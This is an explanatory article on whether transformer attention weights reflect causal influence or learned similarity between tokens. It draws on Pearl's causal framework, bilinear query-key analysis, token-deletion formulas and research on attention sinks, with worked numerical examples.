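# Do attention weights measure causal influence or only similarity between tokens?

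## Attention weights and two meanings of causal influence

Attention moves information between words in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. For each pair of words, the network computes a number, the attention weight, which sets how much one word draws on the other. People often plot these weights as a heatmap and read it as showing which words influenced which. Whether that reading is correct depends partly on which of two things they mean by "influence".

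Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a Google post that introduced the architecture to a wider public, showed the attention heatmap for "it" in the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." The network was trained to translate English into French. Both nouns stand out, "animal" more strongly than "street", but the order flips when "wide" replaces "tired". The two nouns have different genders in French, and the pronoun has to match the noun it refers to. The network translated both sentences correctly.

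One could read the picture as showing that the word "animal" made the network take "it" to mean the animal, and so caused the right French pronoun. Uszkoreit comes close to this reading when he writes that the picture "sheds some light on how the network made the decision". *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the original transformer paper, suggested that attention could make models more interpretable. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) presented an open-source tool for drawing such pictures, on similar grounds. That same year, researchers began to argue over whether attention explains a model's output at all.

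The same heatmap has another possible explanation. The weights come from late in the network, between the fifth and sixth layers. Earlier layers may already have determined what "it" refers to, and the sixth may then give "animal" a high weight because the network's internal description of "it" has come to resemble that of "animal". In that case, the weight is a result of the earlier decision, and removing the weight might change little. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires some knowledge of how the weights arise.

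### How a head computes its weights

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, it can split "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian". Each token gets a vector of numbers, its embedding, together with information about its position in the text. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. A standard layer has an attention part, where information moves between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately.

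Both parts add their output to the vector they started from. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any point it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had 512 numbers per token in its residual stream and six layers in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

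The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, eight of them in that base model. Each head has its own learned matrices, and it uses them to turn every token's residual-stream vector into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To find out how much token i should draw on token j, the head takes the dot product of i's query with j's key (multiply the entries pairwise, add up the results) and divides by √d, where d is the length of the key vector. This gives the attention score. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the resulting attention weights are positive and sum to 1. For all tokens at once:

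A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Z = AV

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the tokens, and A is the matrix that a heatmap shows. Row i of A holds the weights that token i gives to the others, and row i of Z is the head's output for token i. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores would make the gradient of softmax almost zero.

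Here is one row with invented numbers, for a head with d = 4 that computes the weights of "it" over three tokens:

| Token | Query · key | Score (divided by 2) | e to the score | Attention weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| street | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| it | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The head's result for "it" is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33). One more learned matrix maps this back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds it at the position of "it". Elhage and colleagues point out that a head does two separable jobs. The value and output matrices determine what information moves, and the queries and keys determine which tokens it comes from, which is the only part a heatmap shows.

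Language models that generate text from left to right use a "causal mask". To keep the model from using the tokens it has to predict during training, the attention layers set the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. "Causal" here means only that no token can attend to later ones, and has nothing to do with cause and effect. The mask is optional. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) notes that encoders for translation generally do without it. Uszkoreit's heatmap came from an encoder, and a model with a mask could not have produced it. The two sentences are identical up to "it", so a masked model would give "it" the same row of weights in both, and any sign of the choice between animal and street would have to appear at "tired" or "wide" or later.

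### Correlation, intervention and effect

The concepts needed to compare the two stories about "it" come from causal inference, and a medical example illustrates most of them. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) considers a drug that causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. Suppose the drug by itself shortens the illness by three days, patients on the drug take two more aspirins than they otherwise would, and each aspirin prolongs the illness by half a day.

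The drug's direct effect, with aspirin intake held constant, is to cut three days. Its total effect, when patients are free to take aspirin as they like, is to cut 3 − (2 × 0.5) = 2 days. In any system where every relation is linear, the effect along one path is the product of the numbers on its links, and the total effect is the sum of the effects along all the paths.

Hospital records could show that patients who took the drug were ill for longer, on average, than those who didn't, even though the drug shortens illness. This can happen if doctors give the drug mainly to the sickest patients. Severity is then a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Assigning the drug by coin toss is an intervention that removes this confounding, because severity no longer affects who receives the drug.

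In a nonlinear model, a direct effect is no longer a single number. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at the level the patient would take without treatment, which is none, but it works if aspirin is held at some positive dose. Anyone who reports a direct effect therefore has to say what they held fixed and at which value. The same applies to transformers, because softmax is nonlinear.

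Pearl also sorts causal questions into levels, the rungs of what he calls the ladder of causation. In the version that Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives, they are:

- Association: what does seeing one thing tell us about another? Do patients on the drug recover sooner? In symbols this is P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x.
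- Intervention: what happens if we act? Would patients recover sooner if we gave them the drug? This is P(y | do(x)), where "do" marks that someone sets x from outside.
- Counterfactual: what would have happened in this case? One patient took the drug and recovered in five days. How long would the illness have lasted without it?

Evidence from one rung does not by itself answer questions on a higher one. Records alone, however many, cannot show what the drug does, and a trial cannot show what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment, since nobody can both treat and not treat the same person. Assumptions can sometimes make these questions answerable. If severity is the only confounder and the records list it, comparing patients of equal severity and then averaging over the severities gives the effect of the drug. But the records cannot confirm that severity is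 the only confounder, and if it is not, the estimate may be wrong.

### Influence inside the model and causes in the data

A causal claim about a transformer may be about the network or about the world. Influence inside the network is the change in its internal state or output when someone alters something at one token and either holds the rest fixed or lets it recompute. A causal relation in the data holds between the things the tokens stand for, whether or not a network ever processes the text.

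In the sentence "The yard was muddy because it had rained", a language model with a causal mask predicts "rained" from the words before it. Replacing "muddy" with "dusty" would presumably lower the probability of "rained", so "muddy" has a causal influence on the prediction. In the yard, the rain caused the mud. Pearl uses "mud does not cause rain" as an example of an obvious causal fact that scientists long had no way to write as an equation. But the token "rained" has no influence on the model's vector at "muddy", because the mask blocks it. Influence inside the model therefore runs in the opposite direction from causation in the yard. This isn't a mistake by the model, since mud is good evidence of rain and prediction needs only evidence.

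Records of games are easier to study than prose because they list causes before effects, while prose often reverses that order. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024) gives an opening from the board game Othello in which Black's first move flips a disc and so makes Black's second move possible, while White's reply in between does not depend on the first move. These facts about the rules and the board don't establish whether a network that processes the list of moves passes information between them along the same lines.

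The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. Interventions inside the model are easy because a researcher can rerun the network on the same prompt with one number changed, which a doctor can't do with a patient. Observing and intervening also differ less when the variable is the input as a whole. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that for language models all three rungs give probabilities of the same form, as long as one conditions only on the root variable, which no other variable influences.

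In all but the first layer, an attention weight depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, and those layers also affect the output by other routes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss the same difficulty with refusals in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If an internal vector accurately predicts whether a model will refuse a request, the vector may drive the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both. Observation fits either explanation, and only an intervention on the vector can distinguish them. They complain that researchers often report evidence of association in the language of intervention, which also seems true of many captions under attention heatmaps. In the rival explanation of "it" and "animal", the earlier layers are the confounder.

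Still, an attention weight is more than a correlation, because the head multiplies the value vector by it, as in the equation Z = AV. How much that multiplication matters for the output again depends on what is held fixed. Replacing "animal" with another noun changes both its value and its key, so the weights change too. Elhage and colleagues describe holding the weights fixed by running the model once, storing its attention weights, and running it again with the stored weights in place of new ones. In the simplified, attention-only models they study, the output scores then become a linear function of the tokens. This method measures an effect through the values alone, much as one might measure the drug's effect with aspirin held constant, and the result can differ from the effect when the weights are recomputed.

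Experiments on the network alone cannot establish that rain causes mud. Inferring causes in the data from attention weights requires assumptions about how the data were generated and how the network represents them. Rohekar and colleagues, who are among the main advocates of a causal reading, accept this. They write that attention captures associations between tokens and supports only inference on the first rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, but they hold that many of the underlying causal relations can be recovered from those associations under certain assumptions.

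Three readings of an attention weight are in play:

- Learned similarity: the weight reflects how well one token's query matches another's key, under projections that the network learned because they helped it predict. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, find such a "comparison term" in the scores of GPT-2, next to a term that depends on the earlier token alone.
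- Coefficient of a sum: the weight is the number that multiplies a value vector before the head adds it in, so its effect depends on the values and on later layers, and *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) accordingly holds that a large weight does not by itself establish a large influence on the next token.
- Total effect along directed paths: the weight reflects the summed effect of one token on another along every route through a causal graph, as Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, proposed.

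The similarity and coefficient readings are compatible, since the first describes how an attention weight is computed and the second describes how the head uses it. Both concern only the model's internal workings. The directed-path reading makes the much stronger claim that a single pass through a trained network yields information about the causal structure behind the text.

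## How far an attention weight measures similarity

People who describe attention as a measure of similarity usually have the dot product in mind. The dot product of two vectors is large when they point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. A head does compute a dot product, but between a query and a key, and these come from two different learned matrices. If x and y are the residual-stream vectors of two tokens, the query of x is xW_Q and the key of y is yW_K. Before the division by √d, the score of x on y is therefore

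(xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x M yᵀ, where M = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) point out in *The underlying structures of self-attention* that the two learned matrices affect the score only through their product, M, so one can study M and ignore the queries and keys. The expression x M yᵀ is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in x and in y separately. It equals the plain dot product of x and y when M is the identity matrix.

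M doesn't have to reward likeness. Take x = (1, 0), y = (0, 1) and

M = [[0, 3], [0, 0]]

Then xM = (0, 3), so x scores 3 with y. But yM = (0, 0), so y scores 0 with x, and each vector also scores 0 with itself. Plain dot products would have given 0 for the pair and 1 for each vector with itself. This head therefore gives its only high score to a pair of dissimilar vectors, and only when x attends to y. If x can attend to itself and to y, softmax turns the scores of 0 and 3 into weights of 0.05 on x and 0.95 on y.

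One-way matches are useful in language. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) gives the example of "the river flooded the bank". A table of which words occur together is symmetric, so it can't distinguish this sentence from "the bank flooded the river". Separate query and key matrices remove that limitation.

### Symmetric scores and likeness

Any M is the sum of a symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2. The symmetric part contributes the same amount to the score of x on y as to the score of y on x. *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) describes it as setting how much two tokens attend to each other. The antisymmetric part contributes opposite amounts, so it determines which of the two scores is higher. In the example, the symmetric part adds 1.5 in both orders, while the antisymmetric part adds 1.5 in one and subtracts 1.5 in the other.

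In GPT-2, removing the symmetric part of M harms text prediction much more than removing the antisymmetric part. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) replaced M in the model's heads with one of the two parts and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Summed over the heads, removing the symmetric part raised the loss by 2.60, and removing the antisymmetric part raised it by 0.39. Removing the antisymmetric part did not raise the loss by more than 0.02 in any head.

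A symmetric score can still penalise similarity. With the M above, the vector (1, 1) scores 3 with itself, but (1, −1) scores −3 with itself. Each eigenvalue of the symmetric part belongs to a direction in the space of vectors, and two tokens that share that direction score higher if the eigenvalue is positive and lower if it is negative. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) proves that exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues are negative for almost any choice of query and key matrices, as long as the queries have at most half as many dimensions as the residual-stream vectors. All 9,512 heads in the 14 language models that O'Desky inspected fit the rule. Earlier work had found negative eigenvalues in a "self-suppressing" head of GPT-2 and proposed that they caused its behaviour, but their presence alone can't explain it, since practically every head has them.

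The sizes of the eigenvalues do vary with training. Positive eigenvalues outweigh negative ones in 57% of the heads, negative ones outweigh positive ones in 14%, and the two roughly balance in the rest. So similarity probably raises the score more often than it lowers it, but reading a particular head as a similarity measure requires checking which kind it is.

Scores also depend on position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so the score in the first layer expands into four terms, one of which depends only on the two positions. A head can therefore favour the previous token whatever the words are. Models such as Mistral instead use rotary position embedding, which rotates the query relative to the key by angles that depend on the distance between the tokens. The same query and key vectors can then produce a high score when the tokens are adjacent but a low one when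 they are fifty tokens apart.

### Attention as kernel smoothing

There is a more careful version of the similarity reading, which comes from statistics. Suppose you want to estimate the price of a house. You could average the prices of other houses and give more weight to those that resemble yours. The function that measures resemblance is a kernel, and the method is kernel smoothing. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, observe that attention has the same form:

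output for token i = Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), where k(x, y) = exp(x M yᵀ / √d)

Here vⱼ is the value vector of token j, which corresponds to the price, and the sums run over the tokens that token i can attend to. This is the usual attention formula with the softmax written out.

Strictly, a kernel must be symmetric and positive semi-definite. The second condition means that k is a dot product in some feature space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions. Tsai and colleagues note that they use the word more loosely, because attention need not meet either condition. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) shows that dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric indefinite kernel.

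With an asymmetric kernel, the output is still a weighted average, since that only requires positive numbers. But the picture of houses on a map, each drawing on its neighbours, no longer applies, because resemblance between houses is symmetric. In the example, x draws almost entirely on y, while y has no preference for x.

Tsai and colleagues also tested whether transformers need the asymmetry by training models in which W_Q and W_K had to be equal. This constraint changed the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality (higher is better), from 33.98 to 33.78 on German-to-English translation, and perplexity (lower is better) from 24.10 to 24.01 on predicting Wikipedia text. They also tried a symmetric kernel in which the weight decreases as the distance between the two projected vectors grows, which is about as close to literal similarity as attention can get. With this kernel, BLEU was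 34.14 and perplexity was 24.21.

So a transformer can do well when it matches the content of tokens by similarity alone, at least on these two tasks. The text-prediction models still treated tokens asymmetrically in other ways, because a mask hid later tokens and a separate, asymmetric kernel handled position. We also can't infer from this result what models learn when W_Q and W_K are free to differ, as they are in most models whose attention people plot as heatmaps.

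### How the training task shapes the match

Saponati and colleagues argue that how far an attention weight measures similarity depends on what the model has to predict. Models such as BERT learn to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides, while models such as GPT-2 learn to predict each token from the ones before it.

Whenever token j helps to predict token i, gradient descent adds a multiple of the matrix xᵢᵀxⱼ to M. The entry in row a and column b of this matrix is the a-th number of xᵢ times the b-th number of xⱼ. With the earlier vectors x and y, if y helps to predict x, the update is a multiple of [[0, 1], [0, 0]], which is the one-way match in the example. If x also helps to predict y, the update is a multiple of [[0, 0], [1, 0]]. Training on hidden words produces both kinds of update, and their sum is nearly symmetric if the two multiples are similar. Next-token training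 uses each pair of positions in only one order, so there is no second update to balance the first.

In practice, BERT-type models hide only some of the tokens, typically 15 to 30%, and Saponati and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the updates are then symmetric. Their derivation also treats the token being predicted as the source of the query, but in a left-to-right model the query comes from the token just before it.

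They also predict that next-token training produces more large columns than large rows in M. Column b multiplies the b-th number in the attended token's vector, so a few very large columns mean that scores depend heavily on a few features of that token. Their derivation assumes that most tokens serve as context more often than as targets. Every pair has one context token and one target, so the totals are equal, and the assumption is about how these uses are spread over the vocabulary.

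To test both predictions, they define two scores:

- Symmetry: the squared size of the symmetric part minus that of the antisymmetric part, divided by the squared size of M. It is meant to run from −1 (antisymmetric) to 1 (symmetric), with large random matrices near 0. The formula as printed has an extra factor of 2, so the absolute values are uncertain, but comparisons between models still hold.
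- Directionality: the summed size of the unusually large rows minus that of the unusually large columns, divided by their total. It runs from −1 to 1, and negative values mean that columns dominate.

They applied the scores to the M of each whole layer, which adds up its heads, and took the median over layers. Some of the results:

| Model | Training task | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
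| BERT-base | Hidden words | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | Hidden words | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ModernBERT-base | Hidden words | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| BERT-tiny | Hidden words | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| GPT-2 | Next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Next token | 0.03 | −0.17 |

The symmetry prediction holds up fairly well, although ModernBERT is barely more symmetric than GPT-2. The evidence on columns is weaker. BERT-tiny has the most column-heavy matrices of all the language models listed, even though it learned from hidden words, and Llama 3 8B is listed twice, once at −0.65 and once at 0.01. A more convincing experiment trained networks of the same design on the same text, some to predict hidden words and others to predict the next token. The first group was more symmetric, and the second had more dominant columns. This at least rules out differences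 in design and data as the explanation.

Despite its name, the directionality score doesn't measure whether attention runs one way between two tokens, let alone whether one of them causes the other. The M in the example matches x to y and never y to x, but it gets 0 on both scores because its two parts are equally large and its one large column is as large as its one large row.

The size of a part of M also does not reliably indicate its effect. In GPT-2, the symmetric part is only slightly larger than the antisymmetric part, but removing the symmetric part did almost seven times as much damage.

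### Tokens that are alike and tokens that predict

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) explains what M stores early in training, if not similarity. The paper studies a left-to-right transformer that has attention layers but no feed-forward layers, and whose weights all start close to zero. It derives what gradient descent stores in each matrix first.

The matrix that turns final vectors into predictions changes first, and picks up which token tends to follow which. The value matrices come next. M comes last, because changing what a token attends to makes no difference to the prediction until the values and outputs carry some information. Their formulas combine three tables of statistics from the training text:

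- Bigrams: how often one token directly follows another, such as "truck" after "red".
- Interchangeability: how similar the words are that come before each of two tokens. In a collection of simple children's stories, "happy" goes with "sad" and "excited".
- Context: how often one token appears anywhere before another, such as "pond" before "fish".

Only the interchangeability table measures a kind of similarity, and it is symmetric. "Happy" and "sad" are similar in this sense because they can replace each other, even though they have opposite meanings. "Pond" and "fish" are correlated in the text but are rarely interchangeable.

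M combines these tables. At each position in the training text, every earlier token gets credit for how strongly its presence is associated with the next token, or with tokens interchangeable with that next token. This credit, minus an average, is assigned to the pair of the current token and the earlier one. Averaged over the text, the entry for a query token a and a key token b measures how well b predicts what follows a. For example, in a sentence about a pond full of colorful fish, when the model has read as far as "colorful", a high score for "pond" would help because "pond" makes "fish" more likely. The score would be useful even though "colorful" and "pond" are neither similar nor interchangeable.

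Im and colleagues compared the formulas with the weights of a three-layer model trained on the children's stories. With a small learning rate, the cosine similarity between the learned and predicted M stayed above 0.999 throughout 100 passes over the data. With a learning rate ten times higher, the cosine similarity for every matrix was still above 0.7 at the end. In Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model with feed-forward parts, they found strong agreement early in training in all layers except the first. The attention weights later drifted away from the formula, starting in the early layers, so the formula only partly describes M at the end of training.

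They also removed the predicted pattern from the trained three-layer model, one matrix at a time. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, and removing it from one of the value matrices raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53. Removing it from M in any one layer raised the loss to 5.36 at most. This model had learned little beyond word associations, and its M had changed least of all, so the result probably doesn't carry over to large models. In this model, though, M accurately encodes which tokens predict which, and that information has almost no effect on the output.

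### Competition between tokens

A heatmap shows weights rather than scores, and softmax makes each weight depend on all the other scores in its row. If a token attends to two candidates with equal scores, each gets a weight of 1/2. Adding a third with the same score lowers each weight to 1/3, though the first two scores haven't changed.

The same happens with unequal scores. In the invented row for "it" earlier, "animal" had a weight of 0.67 and "street" 0.24. If the sentence also contained "dog", with the same score as "animal", each would get 0.40 and "street" would drop to 0.15. The ratio of "animal" to "street" would stay the same, because the ratio of two weights in a row depends only on the difference between their scores.

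Attention weights don't measure how good a match is in absolute terms. If a token has only two candidates to attend to, each gets a weight of 1/2 whether both score −5 or both score 5. In a model with a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1 whatever the score. Later tokens have more candidates, so their weights tend to be smaller even when the matches are just as good. A weight of 0.4 in one row therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a better match than a weight of 0.1 in another, even within one head.

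Softmax can also give two tokens unequal weights for each other when their scores are equal. Suppose three tokens a, b and c can all see one another, and all scores are 0 except that b and c score 3 with each other. Then a gives b a weight of 1/3, while b gives a less than 0.05, because most of b's attention goes to c. If we used the larger weight to draw an arrow between a and b, its direction would depend on the presence of c, not on a and b themselves.

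### Why direction is not enough for causation

An attention score measures similarity in the sense that it compares two vectors by a rule learned from regularities in text. It need not reflect how alike two tokens are. The score from one token to another can differ from the score in the other direction, likeness can lower a score, and tokens that are not alike can score highly because they predict well together. "Learned relevance for prediction" would be a more accurate description than "only similarity", though each weight also depends on the other scores in its row.

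Attention has a direction, as causation does, but this doesn't by itself show that attention tracks causes, because prediction has a direction too. In English text, the word before "Francisco" is almost always "San", while "San" is followed by many other names. "Francisco" therefore predicts "San" more strongly than "San" predicts "Francisco", although neither word causes the other.

The direction of attention can also fail to match the direction of causation. In the earlier sentence about the muddy yard, a left-to-right model can attend only from "rained" back to "muddy". In "It had rained, so the yard was muddy", it can attend only from "muddy" back to "rained". Both sentences describe the same cause and effect, but the direction of attention depends on the word order. A common cause creates the same problem, since umbrellas help to predict puddles because rain causes both.

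A one-way attention score doesn't establish a one-way effect inside the model either, because the effect also depends on the value vectors and later layers.

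## What one weight contributes to one head's output

A head's output for one token is the weighted sum o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is the attention weight on token j and vⱼ is that token's value vector. If we add a vector δ to vⱼ while holding all the weights and the other value vectors fixed, the output changes by exactly aⱼδ. An attention weight is causal in the strongest sense when it scales the effect of this intervention on the head's output. This follows from the formula without any assumptions about the data.

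An attention weight measures causal influence only within one head at one position. It gives the effect on that head's output per unit of change in the value vector, so it doesn't account for how large that vector is.

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and their values are the single numbers 0.1 and 5 instead of vectors. The output is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59. The first token has nine times the weight of the second but contributes only 0.09, while the second contributes 0.5. A heatmap of the weights would show 90% of the attention on the first token, which supplies about 15% of the output.

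### Deleting a token

Each contribution gives only the effect of setting a token's value to zero while the weights stay fixed. Removing the token would also change the weights, because softmax would spread its weight over the other tokens. The contributions therefore don't establish that the second token matters more.

Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, worked out what happens then. They wanted to know which tokens a language model can drop from its cache, the store of keys and values from earlier text, when memory runs short. Let S be the sum of e to the score over all tokens, so that token i has weight e^(sᵢ)/S. Deleting token j reduces the sum to S(1 − aⱼ), which means that every remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − aⱼ). The new output is (o − aⱼvⱼ)/(1 − aⱼ), and subtracting the old output gives

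change = (o − aⱼvⱼ)/(1 − aⱼ) − o = aⱼ/(1 − aⱼ) × (o − vⱼ)

For the first token this is 9 × (0.59 − 0.1) = +4.41, which takes the output from 0.59 to 5. For the second it is 1/9 × (0.59 − 5) = −0.49, which takes the output to 0.1. Now the first token has the larger effect, by a factor of nine. Here are four interventions on the same head:

| Intervention | Change for the first token | Change for the second token | Larger effect |
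|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the value, keep the weights | +0.9 | +0.1 | First |
| Set the value to 0, keep the weights | −0.09 | −0.5 | Second |
| Delete the token, renormalise the weights | +4.41 | −0.49 | First |
| Raise the score slightly (change per unit) | −0.441 | +0.441 | Equal |

The last row comes from differentiating the softmax, which gives aⱼ(vⱼ − o). The size of the effect, and even its sign, can change depending on what is held fixed, as in Pearl's drug and aspirin example. The first token adds 0.09 to the output, yet deleting it raises the output, because some of its weight moves to a token with a much larger value.

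Experiments on whole models use two methods to remove a token's contribution to a head's output. Attention knockout blocks the token's weight and lets softmax renormalise the others, while Value Zeroing sets the token's value vector to zero.

The deletion formula can also be written as aⱼ times the difference between the weighted average of the remaining values and vⱼ. *MomentKV* (2026) extends this to groups of tokens, where the effect is the group's total weight times the difference between the weighted average of the remaining values and that of the group's values. A token therefore has a large deletion effect if it has a large weight and its value differs from the weighted average of the remaining values.

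With only two tokens, deleting one replaces its value with the other's, so both differences have the same size (4.9 here) and the deletion effects are proportional to the weights. With three tokens, they need not be. Suppose the first token stays the same, but the second is split into two tokens with weights of 0.05 each and values of 5 and −4.8. The output is now 0.1. Deleting the first token leaves the average of 5 and −4.8, which is also 0.1, so the deletion has no effect even though the token has 90% of the attention. Deleting the token with value 5 changes the output by about −0.26.

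At the other extreme, if all the weights are equal, the deletion effect depends only on how far vⱼ is from the average value. *ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) uses that distance alone to decide what to drop from the cache. The method was tested on long-text tasks with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and a cache that held about 2,000. Qwen3.5-4B kept 97.6% of its full-cache accuracy, compared with 62.6% under the better of two methods that rank tokens by attention weights. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 88.1% and 75.5%. In both models, multiplying the distance by aⱼ/(1 − aⱼ), as in a faster version of Goel and colleagues' formula, did worse than using the distance alone.

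That last result is consistent with the formula that includes the weights, which is exact only for the current query. A cache is also used for later queries, and a weight measured now poorly predicts what later tokens will attend to. So these experiments show that value vectors carry information that the weights lack, but they don't cleanly test influence at a single step.

### Weighting by the length of the value vector

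A simple fix is to plot the size of each term in the sum, not just the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed this for transformers in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They pass each value vector through the head's output matrix, multiply it by the attention weight and take the length (the norm) of the result. In the two-token example, this gives 0.09 and 0.5.

They applied the measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT attends heavily to punctuation and to the special markers that open its input and separate its parts, although changing the weights on the separator barely affected its predictions. The contributions of these tokens are small when measured by length. For the separator, the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of the vector it multiplies is −0.69, so larger weights tend to be offset by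 shorter vectors. The correlation is −0.34 for the opening marker and −0.25 for commas and periods.

For all other tokens the correlation is −0.06, so there is no such cancellation. The lengths in a head typically vary by about 22% around their mean, and attention weights often vary much more. A heatmap of weights may therefore rank ordinary words in roughly the same order as one of lengths, but it can be badly wrong about markers and punctuation. Even among words, however, BERT's vectors are shorter for common words than for rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity), while its attention weights are almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06).

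Length ignores direction. In the three-token example, the contributions are 0.09, 0.25 and −0.24. By length, the last two look like the main sources of the output, but they almost cancel each other. Length also corresponds to only one row of the table, where the value is set to zero and the weights stay fixed. It is a better measure of what a token adds to the sum, but it doesn't predict the effect of deleting the token.

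### Attention sinks

The first token in the example, with its large weight and tiny value, is an exaggerated example of an attention sink, which is common in language models. An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives much of the attention whatever its content. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to the marker at the beginning of the sequence.

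Sinks get their weight for reasons other than relevance. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that the first token's key is unusually short but points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so its score is high almost regardless of which token is attending. Its value vector is also short.

Training can produce heads that put large weights on tokens with near-zero values, partly because softmax weights must sum to 1. A head that responds to something specific must still put its weight somewhere when that thing is absent, and a token with a value near zero adds little to the output. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest.

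*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) turns this intuition into a theorem. The task is to output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer softmax model gives substantial weight to ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero, their value vectors must be close to zero, but then the model can't output their average at the trigger. So as the error goes to zero, the weight on the first token must approach 1 at every non-trigger position, with high probability. With several layers, this must happen in at least one layer at some position. If ReLU replaces softmax, so that the weights no longer have to sum to 1, a model can solve the task with no weight on the first token.

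The theorem covers only one artificial task, and sinks have other causes too. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep deep models from blending all the tokens together. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread further through the model's internal vectors if they had removed the opening marker. They also trained small models on contexts of different lengths and found almost no sinks at 128 tokens but many at longer lengths. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sink to a few components. Each component is missing from some other model that still has sinks, so the paper concludes that no single mechanism explains them all.

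If sinks contribute so little, removing them should be harmless. Whether it is depends on the kind of removal:

- Removing the token: Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters with the marker always in first place. Leaving it out afterwards raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. In models trained without a fixed marker, the sink formed on whatever token came first, and adding or leaving out a marker made almost no difference.
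- Removing the heads: Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, switched off the heads that attend most to the first token. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell only from 0.648 to 0.641 in Gemma-3-4B. At 25% it fell from 0.673 to 0.631 in Llama-3.1-8B, but perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55.
- Moving the weight to another sink: Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, edited the keys of sinks among the image tokens of vision-language models. In four models these sinks held 29 to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied 3 to 16% of the length of the attention output. After the edit, their attention went back to a sink in the text, and accuracy changed by at most three points.

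The deletion formula accounts for much of this. If a sink has a value of exactly zero and a weight of 0.9, deleting it multiplies the head's output by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Many heads that used to contribute little would then contribute a lot, which probably explains some of the damage in the first case. Switching off the whole head avoids this because no weight goes to other tokens. In the third case, the image sinks' value vectors point the same way as the text sink's, so moving weight between them changes little.

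Small values aren't always negligible, though. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that sinks add a shared bias to the output at every position, and finds that letting more context flow into them improves performance. Gemma-4 is an exception among the models Zhang and colleagues studied, because its image sinks have values of ordinary size, dominate the output of their layers and affect the answers. Most of its layers attend only within a limited window, often too short to reach the text sink from the question.

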